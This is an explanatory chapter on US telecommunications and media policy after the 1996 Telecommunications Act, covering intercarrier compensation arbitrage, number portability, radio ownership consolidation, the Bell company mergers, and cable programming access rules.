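Section 251(a) of the 1996 Act requires carriers to interconnect, either directly or through a third network. Section 251(b) requires local telephone companies to provide number portability and to arrange "reciprocal compensation," in which each company pays the other for completing its customers' calls. Section 251(c)(2), which applies only to incumbents, requires them to let an entrant connect at any technically feasible point, at just and reasonable rates, and with quality at least equal to what they provide to themselves. Without the requirements in section 251(c)(2), an incumbent could have obeyed the law by offering a distant connection point with too few lines, so that callers to the entrant's customers often got a busy signal.

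Suppose a town has 100,000 telephone customers, of whom 90,000 use the incumbent and 10,000 use an entrant whose network is connected to the incumbent's. If each customer makes 100 calls a month to people chosen at random, the incumbent's customers make 9 million calls, and a tenth of them, 900,000, go to the entrant's customers. The entrant's customers make 1 million calls, and nine tenths of them, also 900,000, go to the incumbent's customers. If both companies charge the same price for completing each other's calls, their payments cancel out whatever the price is, even though one company is nine times the size of the other.

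The payments between phone companies stop canceling out if one company signs up customers who mostly receive calls. In the late 1990s, the obvious such customers were internet service providers. Households reached the internet by dialing a local number and staying connected, sometimes for hours, and the providers rarely made calls.

For example, a household that spends two hours online every evening uses about 3,600 minutes a month. At a hypothetical fee of half a cent a minute, the household's telephone company owes the entrant that serves the internet provider $18 a month. That is more than the roughly $14 an average urban household paid for local service at the time. If completing the call costs $0.002 a minute, Economides's estimate for long-distance calls, the entrant makes a profit of $10.80 a month on a household that isn't its customer. It can afford to serve the internet provider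 for free, or to pay for the provider's business.

Entrants did both, and some committed fraud, according to a later FCC order (2008). The FCC's *Implementation of the Local Competition Provisions in the Telecommunications Act of 1996* (2001) cites industry comments that entrants were completing eighteen times as many minutes of calls as their own customers made. They were billing about $2 billion a year in fees, 90 percent of it for calls to internet providers. The incumbents were partly to blame. They had scorned the entrants' original proposal that neither side should pay, according to Internet News' *FCC to Revise Reciprocal Compensation Rules*. They presumably expected to collect more than they paid.

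The entrants also had a fair point, because completing these calls did cost them something. The FCC thought the internet provider should pay its own telephone company, since the provider could then shop around for a better price. The agency favored bill-and-keep, in which each company charges its own customers and keeps the money. As a transition, it capped the fee at $0.0015 a minute for six months, $0.0010 for the next eighteen, and $0.0007 after that. In the example, the monthly payment falls from $18 to $5.40 and eventually to $2.52. To avoid arguments about which calls went to internet providers, the FCC presumed that any traffic above a ratio of three to one did. It also let an incumbent pay the lower fees only if it offered to charge the same rates for the calls it received.

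In 2011 the FCC made bill-and-keep the goal for all payments between carriers. By then, local companies with high access charges had begun a similar scheme in long distance, sharing the revenue with businesses that attracted large numbers of calls. The FCC's *Updating the Intercarrier Compensation Regime To Eliminate Access Arbitrage* (2023) shows that the agency was still fighting such abuses more than a decade later. The duty to connect was sound throughout, but any fee well above the cost of a call gave companies a reason to generate calls.

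### Keeping a telephone number

Number portability needs a shared database that each network uses to look up where to send a call. No company can offer portability alone, because the carrier losing the customer has to cooperate with the one gaining them.

Suppose changing carriers costs a customer $60 worth of time and trouble, and the customer would stay with the new carrier for two years. The current carrier can then charge up to $2.50 a month more than an equally good rival without losing the customer. Number portability reduces this markup by making it easier to switch, but economists could not be sure that it would lower prices overall. Carriers that can overcharge customers later have a reason to offer them low prices at the start, and portability weakens that reason. Carriers may also pass the cost of the shared portability system on to customers.

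*Measuring the effects of mobile number portability on service prices* (Lyons, 2010) describes a study by Brian Viard of toll-free business numbers in the United States. In 219 AT&T contracts, prices were 4.4 percent lower after portability began, while contracts without toll-free service showed no such change. That comparison makes the result fairly convincing, though the study covers only large business customers of one company.

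American wireless carriers had to offer number portability from November 24, 2003. *The economic impact of wireless number portability* (Park, 2011) found that prices fell by 0.97 percent for plans with the fewest minutes, 4.84 percent for medium plans and 6.81 percent for plans with the most. The saving was 19 cents a month on the smallest plans and more than $10 on the largest. *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition* (Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu, 2025) uses similar data on advertised plans from January 2003 to June 2004 and estimates that prices fell by 5.4 percent, or about $130 over a two-year contract.

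The second estimate falls to 2.1 percent when Chen and colleagues leave out the months at either end of the period. A bigger problem is that every market adopted portability on the same day. Without an unaffected group for comparison, anything else that lowered prices that winter could look like an effect of portability. The larger carriers did cut prices more, which is some evidence that portability had an effect, since they had more locked-in customers to lose.

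Customers also moved to better networks. Verizon had the highest quality scores and AT&T's wireless business had the lowest. The two cut prices by almost the same percentage, but Verizon's average market share rose by 1.3 percentage points while AT&T's fell by 4.2. Verizon was already the largest carrier in many cities, so portability helped customers here without shifting them to small companies.

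The effect of number portability depended heavily on how quickly carriers had to transfer numbers. Lyons compared 30 countries between 1999 and 2006. Where regulators required transfers within five days, prices fell by about 8 or 9 percent after a year and by 12 to 15 percent in the long run. Where carriers could take longer, he found no significant effect. He could not rule out that countries with strict deadlines also had stricter regulators in other ways, but British experience also suggests that speed mattered. When a transfer took 25 days on average, 12 percent of residential customers who changed carriers kept their numbers. After the average fell to five days, about 18 percent of residential customers and 80 percent of businesses that changed carriers did. In the United States, a wireless transfer typically took two or three hours.

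A study of South Korea that Lyons cites found that number portability reduced switching costs by more than 35 percent, and more customers changed carriers. Prices kept falling at about the same rate as before. So portability can make it easier for customers to leave without visibly speeding up price declines.

### When people use several networks at once

In 2001 the FCC tried to apply interconnection to instant messaging. It approved AOL's merger with Time Warner on the condition that AOL, which had the leading messaging service, make it work with competing services. The FCC removed the condition in 2003. By then Microsoft and Yahoo had attracted users of their own, and many people used more than one service.

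Using more than one competing network at once, which economists call multihoming, weakens network effects. In 1900, joining a second telephone network meant paying for a second line and a second telephone. A second messaging program was free, so people could try a small service without losing touch with their friends on AOL. Two people can stay in contact as long as one of them uses both services.

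The FCC also noted that Microsoft and Yahoo had not connected their services with each other, and that the condition might have discouraged AOL from launching more advanced features. AOL later lost its lead without any such duty. This one case does not show that using several services is always enough. Nuechterlein and Shelanski, who cite it as a precedent, acknowledge that people could easily try other search engines but mostly kept using Google. They also describe how Microsoft's Windows Phone failed partly because too few developers wrote applications for it. Customers could not have solved that problem by carrying a second phone.

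### What made these rules easier to police

Regulators had to do much less to enforce these rules than to enforce leasing.

| Rule | What the incumbent provides | Price regulators must set | Usual sign of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | A standard jack | None for the device | An approved device doesn't work |
| Portability | Release of the number | Only a share of the system's cost | The number doesn't move on time |
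| Interconnection | A connection and completed calls | A fee per minute, or none under bill-and-keep | Calls fail |
| Leasing | Loops, switches and transport | A price for each element in each state | Late or faulty orders |

The simple interface probably mattered most. A manufacturer that met the standard for the jack did not need to know how AT&T's switches worked, and AT&T could replace those switches without consulting the manufacturer. By contrast, an entrant leasing a switch depended on the incumbent's ordering, repair and billing systems every day. When an order went wrong, regulators could not easily tell sabotage from an ordinary mistake.

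Pricing explains much of the rest, since the worst abuse of interconnection came from the only part that needed a price. Portability also had the advantage that every carrier both lost and gained customers through it, so a carrier that delayed transfers could expect others to delay transfers in return.

A breach can be hard to detect when a rule sets no performance standard. For example, a British carrier that took 25 days to transfer a number was still offering portability. The right to attach equipment also took a long time to establish. About twenty years passed between the Hush-A-Phone ruling and the standard jack, and AT&T and the regulators spent most of that time arguing about which devices could harm the network.

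## Ownership limits lifted: radio stations and the Bell mergers

While entrants were leasing lines and connecting their networks, radio owners were buying each other and the Bell companies were merging. Both industries became far more concentrated within five years, though the Act is more clearly responsible for radio's consolidation.

### The new radio limits

Before 1996, one company could own at most 20 AM and 20 FM stations nationwide, plus three more of each if small businesses or minority owners controlled them. Section 202 of the Act abolished this limit and raised the limits within each local market. The FCC's *Review of the Radio Industry, 2001* (2001) lists the new scale of local limits.

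| Commercial stations in the market | Most one owner may hold | Most in the same service (AM or FM) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 or more | 8 | 5 |
| 30 to 44 | 7 | 4 |
| 15 to 29 | 6 | 4 |
| 14 or fewer | 5, and no more than half the stations | 3 |

From 1992 to 1996, an owner could have at most four radio stations in a large market. During that period, the FCC also presumed that a purchase was against the public interest if it gave the buyer more than 25 percent of the local audience (FCC 2001). The new limits were based only on the number of stations, so an owner could have eight regardless of how many people listened to them.

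For some years the limits were also looser than they looked. The FCC defined a market by overlapping signals. It included distant stations that reached only part of the area when it measured the market's size, but left out some of the buyer's own stations when it counted the buyer's holdings. Two FCC commissioners warned that one company could end up owning every station that served a community, according to the Center for Public Integrity. One of them, Susan Ness, later said that everyone in the business knew the definition "was a joke." The FCC decided in 2003, after most of the buying was over, to switch to the market boundaries that advertisers use, where those exist.

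### Clear Channel and the fall in the number of owners

Clear Channel, a broadcaster based in San Antonio, was already close to the old national limit. Clear Channel Communications (1996) reported that it owned 36 radio stations at the end of 1995 and operated seven more. A 1996 company prospectus gives 72 owned or operated, while the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 108-903* gives 60 for that year. The figures probably differ because the company was buying so quickly that the count depends on the month. Clear Channel owned 453 stations by October 1998, and by March 2001 the FCC counted 972, or 1,166 with purchases that had not yet closed. The company eventually reached about 1,200.

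Clear Channel's largest step was its merger with AMFM in 2000. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires Clear Channel and AMFM to Divest 99 Radio Stations* (2000) put the price at $23.5 billion and called the required sale the largest ever in radio. The FCC (2000) made its approval conditional on the sale of 122 stations in 37 areas. So antitrust law still had some force, but both agencies were protecting competition within particular cities, and neither had a rule against one company owning a thousand stations across the country.

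The number of commercial radio station owners in the country fell 25 percent in five years, from 5,133 in March 1996 to 3,836, while the number of stations rose 7 percent. Radio & Television Business Report's *FCC: Radio rates up, listenership down* gives the FCC's count for 2007 as 3,121 owners. Most of the change came early. According to Radio World's *Radio Since 1996*, an average of 18.5 percent of stations changed hands each year from 1996 to 2000, compared with 7.8 percent from 2001 to 2006.

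National figures exaggerate the effect of consolidation on any one listener and understate its effect on a local advertiser. In 2001 Clear Channel owned only about 9 percent of the country's commercial stations, and a company with one station in each of a thousand towns would not have reduced anyone's choice. But the average number of owners in a local market fell from 13.5 in 1996 to 9.9 in 2002, according to the Center for Effective Government, and revenue was concentrated among fewer owners than that.

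In the 50 largest markets, the leading owner took an average of 36 percent of radio advertising revenue in 2001, the second took 25 percent, and the next two split 26 percent. Leaving out all the smaller owners, the HHI was at least

36² + 25² + 13² + 13² = 2,259

In the 100 smallest markets, where the corresponding shares were 50, 28 and 17 percent, it was at least 3,428. Both figures are well above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market. They are based on the assumption that radio advertising is a separate market, which one of the FCC's 2002 studies supports. The study found no statistically significant evidence that local advertisers substitute television for radio, and only limited substitution between newspapers and radio.

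The FCC's staff wrote that the rise in local concentration from 1996 to 1998, and the smaller rise that followed up to 2000, could "be largely attributed" to the higher local limits. Abolishing the national limit explains Clear Channel's size, but the higher local limits probably mattered more to competition.

### What happened to programs, prices and news

Fewer owners do not necessarily mean fewer kinds of programming. Suppose 100,000 listeners in a town want pop music and 30,000 want jazz. If two companies each own one station, both will play pop, because half of the pop audience (50,000) is larger than the whole jazz audience. A company that owns both stations can keep all 100,000 pop listeners on one and gain the 30,000 jazz listeners on the other.

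The economists Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel, whose work the FCC review cites, studied consolidation by comparing markets of different sizes, where the Act had raised the ownership limits by different amounts. They found that consolidation discouraged new stations but increased the number of formats relative to the number of stations, with some evidence that it also increased the total number of formats. The same strategy can increase variety and weaken competition, because a group whose stations cover every format leaves less room for a newcomer.

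The FCC's count was steadier, at about ten formats per market from 1996 to 2001, with slight declines in some large markets and slight increases in most small ones, but its categories were broad. ScienceBlog's *Commercial Radio Station Ownership Consolidation Shown to Harm Artists and the Public* summarizes a study by the Future of Music Coalition, an advocacy group for musicians. The group agreed that the number of formats had grown, but found many of the same songs on the playlists of supposedly different formats. Both findings can be true, and listeners who wanted unfamiliar music had reason to complain about a change that the format count did not measure.

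In a 2007 study for the FCC, the economist Tasneem Chipty also found that consolidation had not reduced the variety of formats. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The FCC's 10 Commissioned Economic Research Studies on Media Ownership*, the economist who reviewed the study warned that its results were correlations and that there were thousands of them. At the usual 5 percent significance level, 2,000 unrelated pairs of variables would produce about 100 "significant" results by chance. The reviewer advised readers to trust only patterns that held up across several versions of the analysis.

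The evidence on advertising prices conflicts. Radio World reports that the FCC found the cost of radio advertising nearly doubled in the eleven years after the Act, while consumer prices rose 29 percent. The average audience fell by 6.6 percent between 1998 and 2006. George Williams, the FCC economist who wrote the review, thought consolidation might have given owners market power. But an economic boom also raised demand for advertising in the late 1990s, and national data can't separate the two effects. Chipty compared local markets and found no significant effect of local consolidation on prices. Her comparison is the better test of the local limits, although markets where owners consolidated may have differed from others in ways she could not measure.

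Evidence on local news is thinner. The most relevant of the FCC's 2007 studies covers television stations, some of which shared an owner with local radio stations. The economist Jeffrey Milyo recorded 312 late newscasts on 104 stations in the week before the 2006 election. Stations that shared an owner with a local radio station spent 80 to 100 seconds less on state and local politics, a reduction of about half. Stations whose parent companies reached more households spent more time on it. The study's reviewer found coding errors and could not reproduce every result, but thought the main ones would hold. Because the study covered only television, on three evenings in 27 cities, it can't settle how consolidation affected radio news.

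Critics of Clear Channel usually mention Minot, North Dakota, where a derailed train released a cloud of ammonia one night in January 2002. Clear Channel owned the city's six commercial stations, and the police had trouble reaching anyone at the stations to broadcast a warning. The company said the police had not used the emergency alert equipment properly, but whoever was at fault, the police would have had more people to call if each station had had a different owner.

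### Debt, and the limits in 2026

Radio companies bought stations largely with borrowed money, and FCC staff were already noting their heavy debts in 2001. In late 2006 the private equity firms Bain Capital and Thomas H. Lee Partners agreed to buy Clear Channel, and the FCC (2006) invited comments on the transfer that winter. The sale closed in 2008 and left the company with about $20 billion of debt just as a recession was cutting advertising. The company, renamed iHeartMedia, filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and emerged a year later with much less debt. Coats (2026) reported in *iHeart Extends Debt Again As Multiplatform Losses Persist In Q2* that it was still losing money and postponing its repayments in August 2026.

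Cumulus, the second-largest owner of radio stations in 2001, has gone bankrupt twice. The second time, its creditors canceled about $600 million of debt in exchange for ownership, according to Talkers' *Cumulus Exits Chapter 11 Reorganization* (2026). Jacobson (2026) reported in *FCC Grants Cumulus Bankruptcy Emergence Plans, With Promises* that the company promised to keep its newsroom staff for 24 months to get the FCC's approval.

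These failures are good evidence that owning many stations did not bring lasting monopoly profits, especially once listeners and advertisers could go online. But they did little to reverse the concentration, because the lenders took over the companies with most of their stations still together, even when shareholders lost everything.

The local radio limits in force at the start of December 2026 are essentially the ones Congress wrote in 1996. The FCC's *2022 Quadrennial Regulatory Review* (2025) explains that a federal appeals court upheld them in July 2025 and decided that the FCC may use its periodic reviews to loosen ownership rules but not to tighten them. Another appeals court had earlier held that the agency could do either. If the newer reading prevails, any limit the FCC relaxes in a review will be hard to restore without Congress.

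The FCC plans to vote on December 17, 2026 to turn its limits on radio station ownership into baselines, which a company could exceed by persuading the agency that the deal serves the public interest. The order would also end the separate ceilings on AM and FM stations, so an owner in a large market could hold eight FM stations, up from five. Keys (2026), in *FCC to eliminate radio station ownership rules in December*, expects the measure to pass along party lines. The main broadcasters' association welcomes it as a way to compete with streaming and technology companies, while the National Association of Black Owned Broadcasters has warned that dropping the AM and FM ceilings could speed up consolidation and reduce minority ownership. In its draft, the FCC predicts a shift from AM to FM, according to Coats (2026) in *FCC Sees New Ownership Rules as Potential Lifeline for AM*. In August, the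 FCC (2026) replaced the national ceiling on television ownership, by then 39 percent of the audience, with case-by-case review.

### Long distance in exchange for an open local network

Section 271 of the Act let each Bell company immediately sell long-distance service outside its own region, but required it to get the FCC's approval for each state within the region.

An application normally had to show that at least one competitor was serving homes and businesses, mainly over its own facilities (which the FCC took to include leased network elements). The Bell company also had to satisfy a 14-item checklist, most of which repeated the access rules already described. Other items covered things an entrant would need once it had customers, such as emergency calls, directory listings, space on telephone poles, and dialing without extra digits. The FCC had 90 days to decide. It had to consult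 the state commission and give "substantial weight" to the Justice Department's opinion, and it could approve the application only if it found that approval was in the public interest.

Section 271 gave the Bell companies a reason to cooperate with entrants, which most of the access rules did not. We can estimate how strong that reason was from the earlier invented example of a $40 telephone line. A Bell company that spends $7 on selling and billing and $3 on running the line keeps $30 a month. If a rival wins the customer and leases the whole line for $20, the Bell company keeps $17, so each lost customer costs it $13 a month.

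Suppose a Bell company loses 15 percent of its customers by opening its network, which costs it $1.95 a month per original customer. If long distance earns $5 a month from each customer who buys it, 39 percent of the original customers must sign up for the company to break even. Falling long-distance prices reduced the gain from entering that market, and larger leasing discounts raised the cost of opening the network. This fits Economides's complaint that the Bell companies preferred to wait, although they did eventually apply everywhere.

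Once the FCC had approved a Bell company's application to sell long-distance service, the company had less reason to serve its local competitors well. Within months of getting approval for New York in December 1999, Bell Atlantic was losing track of large numbers of its rivals' orders, and it agreed to pay the federal government $3 million. The FCC could fine a company or suspend its approval, but taking long-distance service away from millions of customers was hardly a credible threat.

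### From seven Bell companies to three

The mergers began while the FCC was still rejecting applications under section 271.

| Completed | Merger | Bell companies left |
|---|---|---|
| April 1997 | SBC and Pacific Telesis | 6 |
| August 1997 | Bell Atlantic and NYNEX | 5 |
| October 1999 | SBC and Ameritech | 4 |
| June 2000 | Bell Atlantic and GTE, forming Verizon | 4 |
| June 2000 | Qwest and US West | 4 |
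| November 2005 | SBC and AT&T, keeping the AT&T name | 4 |
| January 2006 | Verizon and MCI | 4 |
| December 2006 | AT&T and BellSouth | 3 |

According to Brookings, Verizon, SBC, BellSouth and Qwest provided 95 percent of local service in 2001. That is probably their share of the incumbents' lines, since entrants had roughly a tenth of all lines by 2002.

The Act set no ownership limit for these companies. It made telephone mergers harder in one respect, by repealing the FCC's old power to exempt them from antitrust law. But it also ended the 1982 settlement, which had prohibited AT&T from buying any Bell company. The Justice Department and the FCC then judged each merger separately and approved all of them.

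The purchases of AT&T and MCI differed from the earlier mergers. SBC and Ameritech served different states and barely competed, whereas AT&T and MCI were the two largest local competitors outside the Bell companies and also had more than half of the long-distance market, according to *The Failure of Competition Under the 1996 Telecommunications Act* (Kimmelman, Cooper and Herrera, 2006). Kimmelman, Cooper and Herrera, who all worked for consumer groups that had opposed the mergers, put the telephone companies' share at 85 percent of local customers, 75 percent of long distance, and more than half of wireless. They blame regulators for approving mergers based on expected competition that never came.

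### Promises to compete elsewhere

The FCC recognized this problem in 1997, when it found that Bell Atlantic had been planning to sell local service in New York before it agreed to merge with NYNEX, the incumbent there. The agency approved the merger after the companies made promises about how they would treat entrants.

The FCC named three harms from the merger of SBC and Ameritech. The merger would remove each company as a possible competitor in the other's territory. It would also leave regulators with fewer companies to compare. If one Bell company was willing to offer something, that was good evidence that another could. Finally, it would strengthen the merged company's motive to treat entrants badly. When a company like MCI has trouble in Texas, it becomes a weaker competitor in Illinois too, so a company that owns the network in both states benefits in both.

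The FCC still approved the merger in October 1999, with 30 conditions. The best known required SBC to enter 30 large markets outside its region within about 30 months. SBC would have to pay up to $40 million for each market it missed, or nearly $1.2 billion if it missed them all. SBC itself had offered this plan as a benefit of the merger, saying it needed Ameritech's size to serve its large business customers across the country.

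The condition was easier to meet than it sounds. At first, SBC needed little more than a switch and three customers to count as having entered a city. It scaled back its plans in 2001 and never became a serious competitor to the other Bell companies. The FCC could not easily require SBC to compete hard in the cities it entered. Verizon made a similar promise in 2000, to spend $500 million on competing outside its region, and this also had little effect on the other Bell companies.

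Conditions about access were easier to enforce because entrants that could not get a service had a strong reason to complain, while nobody in the 30 cities had a comparable reason to complain that SBC was advertising too little. In 2002 the FCC fined SBC $6 million for refusing to lease shared transport in the former Ameritech states on the terms it had promised, and a federal appeals court upheld the fine.

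### Why the Bell companies stayed at home

In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly*, telephone and internet customers accused the remaining Bell companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territory. They relied mainly on how strange the companies' behavior looked. SBC owned the telephone company in most of Connecticut, for example, and Verizon served the states around it, yet neither seriously tried to win the other's customers. Richard Notebaert, the head of Qwest, had also said that competing in another Bell company's territory might be "a good way to turn a quick dollar" but that this did not make it right.

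In May 2007 the Supreme Court ruled seven to two that the case should be dismissed. The majority held that similar behavior was not enough without facts that plausibly suggested an agreement. It thought the former monopolists were more likely "sitting tight, expecting their neighbors to do the same thing." Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, would have made the companies answer the accusation and allowed at least some investigation. The case ended before the customers could search the companies' files, so the decision does not establish that there was no agreement.

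The arithmetic suggests that the companies didn't need one, because each could work out the result on its own. In the same example, a Bell company that leases lines in its neighbor's territory earns an entrant's margin of $13 a month on every customer it wins. If the neighbor does the same, the first company loses $13 a month on every customer it gives up. If they take equal numbers of customers from each other, both end up where they started, minus what they spent on advertising and price cuts.

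A Bell company also had a legal reason to stay out of neighboring territories. It was arguing in court that the leasing rules were ruinous and that nobody could build a business on them. A profitable subsidiary leasing lines in one of those territories would have undermined that argument.

AT&T and MCI had almost no local customers to lose, so they entered local markets without worrying about retaliation. This is the best argument against letting the Bell companies buy them, because the number of competitors in a market can matter less than whether any of them has no existing business there to protect.

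### Would the mergers have happened anyway?

Defenders of the Bell mergers cite scale economies and new technology. The scale argument is weaker than it looks because the natural monopoly described earlier was local, and owning the wires in Chicago does not make the wires in Dallas cheaper. A merger between regions can save on headquarters staff, software and equipment, and large business customers may like dealing with one supplier, but many mergers offer benefits like these.

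Radio owners had a stronger case for local savings than the Bell companies did, because stations in the same city can share a building, engineers and a sales force. But unlike the Bell mergers, radio mergers usually joined companies that had been competing for the same advertisers, so they also directly reduced competition.

Technology is a better explanation for the deals of 2005 and 2006. Mobile companies were including long-distance calls in their monthly plans, internet telephony was spreading, and selling long distance by itself was becoming a poor business. When the FCC approved AT&T's sale to SBC, it gave considerable weight to AT&T's withdrawal from the household market. But AT&T withdrew just after the government chose not to defend the leasing rules that AT&T's local business depended on. Technology would probably have ended AT&T as a separate long-distance company within some years,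 but regulators had some say in whether it also had to disappear as a local competitor. AT&T was still an important supplier to large businesses. In that market, the Justice Department required only that SBC and Verizon give up some fiber connections to office buildings in 19 metropolitan areas.

No radio company could have owned 1,200 stations while the limit was 40, whatever the technology. The FCC had been raising that limit on its own, from 12 AM and 12 FM stations in the 1980s to 18 of each in 1992 and 20 of each in 1994, so some consolidation would have come without the Act. A company history from the Museum of Broadcast Communications dates Clear Channel's first wave of acquisitions to these earlier changes. At that pace, though, national limits would have kept owners to dozens of stations for years.

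The Act affected the Bell companies less directly. It ended the antitrust settlement that had broken up AT&T, gave the Bells a route into long distance, and left merger decisions to officials who hoped competition was coming. Section 271 delayed the most important deal, between SBC and AT&T. When the two companies discussed a merger in 1997, the FCC's chairman, Reed Hundt, called such a combination "unthinkable," and SBC could not yet have sold AT&T's long-distance service to customers in its own region. By the end of 2003, SBC had approval to sell long distance in every state it served.

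## Cable mergers and the right of rivals to buy programming

Cable companies also merged for decades, and like the Bell companies they mostly bought firms in other places, not direct competitors. But in 1992, before the 1996 Act, Congress required cable companies that owned television channels to sell those channels to rival satellite companies. The rule had a gap, which offers some evidence of what cable companies do when they don't have to sell.

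### Price control comes and goes

Congress changed its policy on cable prices three times in twelve years. The Cable Act of 1984 ended most local control of prices, taking full effect at the end of 1986. The Cable Act of 1992 restored price control. According to Hazlett's *Economic and Political Consequences of the 1996 Telecommunications Act*, the FCC froze rates in April 1993, then ordered a 10 percent cut that September and another 7 percent cut in July 1994.

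By October 1994 the average bill was about 10 percent below its earlier trend. Lower prices should have attracted more customers, but subscriber growth slowed sharply, and Hazlett concludes that cable companies had responded by lowering quality. This inference seems fair, because growth picked up in 1995 after the FCC let companies charge more for adding channels. The 1996 Act ended price control above the basic tier on March 31, 1999, but the FCC had already dropped much of it by then.

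Over the longer run, cable prices rose much faster than inflation. The FCC's *Review of the Commission's Program Access Rules* (2010) puts the usual cable package at $22.35 a month in 1995 and $49.65 in 2008, a 122 percent increase, while consumer prices rose 38 percent. Added channels explain only part of the increase. Kimmelman and colleagues report that cable prices rose 64 percent in the decade after the Act even after adjusting for added channels.

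Congress expected telephone companies to hold cable prices down. Before 1996 the FCC had spent nine years on a plan called video dialtone, under which a telephone company would build a television network and carry other companies' programs on it as a common carrier. Hazlett counts 851 filings in that proceeding and one licensed system, in Dover, New Jersey, which signed up 1,250 subscribers. Ordinary entry did only slightly better after the 1996 Act allowed it. By 1999 the two largest new wired companies, Ameritech and RCN, offered a second choice to about 2 percent of the market. SBC bought Ameritech that year and sold its cable business in 2001. The Bell companies did not return to television on a large scale until about 2007. *The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets* (Crawford, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports that telephone companies had 6.9 million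 of the country's 100.8 million pay-television subscribers at the end of 2010.

Prices were usually lower where a second wired network arrived. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, compared six markets that had a second network with six similar markets that did not. It reported in 2004 that the usual cable package cost 15 to 41 percent less in five of the six markets with a second network. The sample is small, and companies choose where to build, so competition may not explain the whole difference.

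Satellite competition seems to have had a weaker effect. *Vertical Foreclosure in Video Programming Markets* (2007) cites a 2004 FCC survey in which cable rates were 3.7 percent lower where satellite companies had at least 15 percent of subscribers. It also cites two studies that put the effect at roughly $4 a month, or about 9 percent of a typical bill at the time.

### One cable company per region

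| Completed | Buyer | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | AT&T | TCI, then the largest cable company |
| 2000 | AT&T | MediaOne |
| 2002 | Comcast | AT&T's cable business |
| 2006 | Comcast and Time Warner | Most of Adelphia, divided between them |
| 2016 | Charter | Time Warner Cable and Bright House |
| 2026 | Charter | Cox |

AT&T bought TCI partly to reach homes without leasing wires from the Bell companies. Hazlett points out that the shares of the other large telephone companies fell when AT&T announced the deal, which suggests that investors expected more competition in telephone service. They expected too much, since AT&T sold the cable business three years after buying TCI. Their reaction is also weak evidence about television, because none of the companies compared was mainly a cable company.

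Cable companies also swapped systems until each had whole regions to itself. Comcast and Time Warner traded systems in the same set of deals that divided Adelphia between them, and Time Warner gained about 3.5 million subscribers, according to the FCC. Kimmelman and colleagues calculated that the two companies together would then have nearly half of all pay-television subscribers. The FCC reports that by 2010 more than 77 percent of cable customers were in a regional cluster.

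An even swap of cable systems leaves both companies' national shares unchanged, and no household loses a choice of cable company, because each home had only one. A cluster can also save money on technicians and local advertising. Any harm comes from what a company that dominates a region can do with the channels it owns.

Charter agreed to buy Cox in May 2025. Charter had 31.4 million customers and Cox about 6.3 million. Three FCC bureau and office chiefs approved the deal in February 2026, finding no significant likelihood of material harm to the public (FCC, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2026). The advocacy group Public Knowledge, a communications workers' union and two other groups had asked the agency to refuse. California's utilities regulator approved the deal on August 13, with conditions on consumer protection and broadband investment (CPUC, 2026). The $34.5 billion deal closed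 a week later, creating the country's largest internet and video provider (Manfredi, *Charter Closes $34.5 Billion Cox Merger*, 2026).

### The limit on national size

No fixed cap on a cable company's share of subscribers applied to Charter's merger, although the 1992 Act had directed the FCC to set one. The agency had earlier set the cap at 30 percent of the country's pay-television subscribers because it wanted to protect channel makers, which might fail if a few very large distributors refused to carry them.

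The FCC reasoned that a new channel needed a chance to reach about 40 percent of subscribers. If the two largest cable companies each had 30 percent and both refused to carry the channel, 40 percent would remain. In *Time Warner Entertainment v. FCC* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the 30 percent limit because the agency had no evidence that two companies would act together. If only one company refused, it could have 60 percent of subscribers and still leave 40 percent for the channel.

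FCC (2005) considered other grounds for a limit, including bargaining theory and an economics experiment. The agency adopted the 30 percent limit again in 2007, and the same court struck it down in *Comcast v. FCC* (2009), this time because the FCC had not properly considered satellite companies, which by then served about a third of subscribers. If Comcast refused to carry a channel, satellite companies could carry it, and viewers who wanted it could switch to them. So if the access rule helped satellite companies grow, it also helped defeat the ownership limit.

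### When refusing to sell a channel pays

The access rule, section 628 of the Communications Act, prohibits unfair practices by cable companies that significantly hinder a rival from providing programming. Congress required the FCC to write rules against three practices in particular: exclusive contracts between a cable company and a channel in which a cable company has an ownership stake, unfavorable prices or terms for rivals, and pressure on such a channel not to sell to rivals.

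A cable company that owns a channel gives up fees when it refuses to sell the channel to rivals, but it may gain customers. Suppose it owns the channel that shows a region's baseball team. Satellite companies have 200,000 customers there and would pay $3 a month for each, or $600,000 in total. If the cable company refuses, a fifth of those customers (40,000) switch to cable, where each is worth $20 a month in profit, or $800,000 in total. These figures are invented, although $3 is close to the $2.85 that Comcast's Philadelphia sports channel cost per subscriber in 2010.

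If the cable company serves half the region, it gets about half of the switching customers, worth $400,000, so it earns more by selling the channel. If it serves the whole region, it gets all of them, worth $800,000, and earns more by refusing to sell. It breaks even at 75 percent of the region. A system swap can therefore give a company a reason to stop selling the channel even if its national size stays the same.

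New rivals are especially vulnerable to being refused programming. A rival with 1,000 customers would pay only $3,000 a month for the channel, so the channel's owner loses almost nothing now by refusing to sell, and may gain a lot later by keeping the rival small. The FCC made this point about the telephone companies when they began selling television.

### The gap for channels delivered by land line

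The three specific prohibitions covered only channels that reached cable systems by satellite. An earlier version of the 1992 bill would also have covered channels delivered over land lines, but Congress dropped that provision without explaining why. Regional clusters made land delivery more practical, because a company could run fiber between neighboring systems. Comcast used land lines for its sports channel in Philadelphia, Cox for the channel with the San Diego Padres' games, and Cablevision for some sports programming in New York. All three kept this programming from at least some rivals. When rivals complained about Comcast and Cablevision in the late 1990s, the FCC found no proof that either company had chosen land lines to evade the prohibitions.

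In 2006 the FCC used a regression, which compares markets while adjusting for other differences between them, to estimate how the lack of a local sports channel affected satellite subscriptions. It found that the share of households with satellite service was 40 percent lower in Philadelphia and 33 percent lower in San Diego than it would have been if satellite companies had been able to buy the channel. A 40 percent reduction would mean, for example, that 12 of every 100 households had satellite service instead of 20. The FCC found no statistically significant effect in Charlotte, where the missing channel showed the Bobcats, a new basketball team with a small following.

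Cable companies chose where to refuse to sell programming, and delivery by land was easiest where one company already dominated the region, so this is not a clean experiment. Satellite service may have been less popular in those places for reasons the regression did not account for. The result for Charlotte eases this concern because it suggests that the loss depended on how much people wanted to watch the team, but the estimates rest on only three cities.

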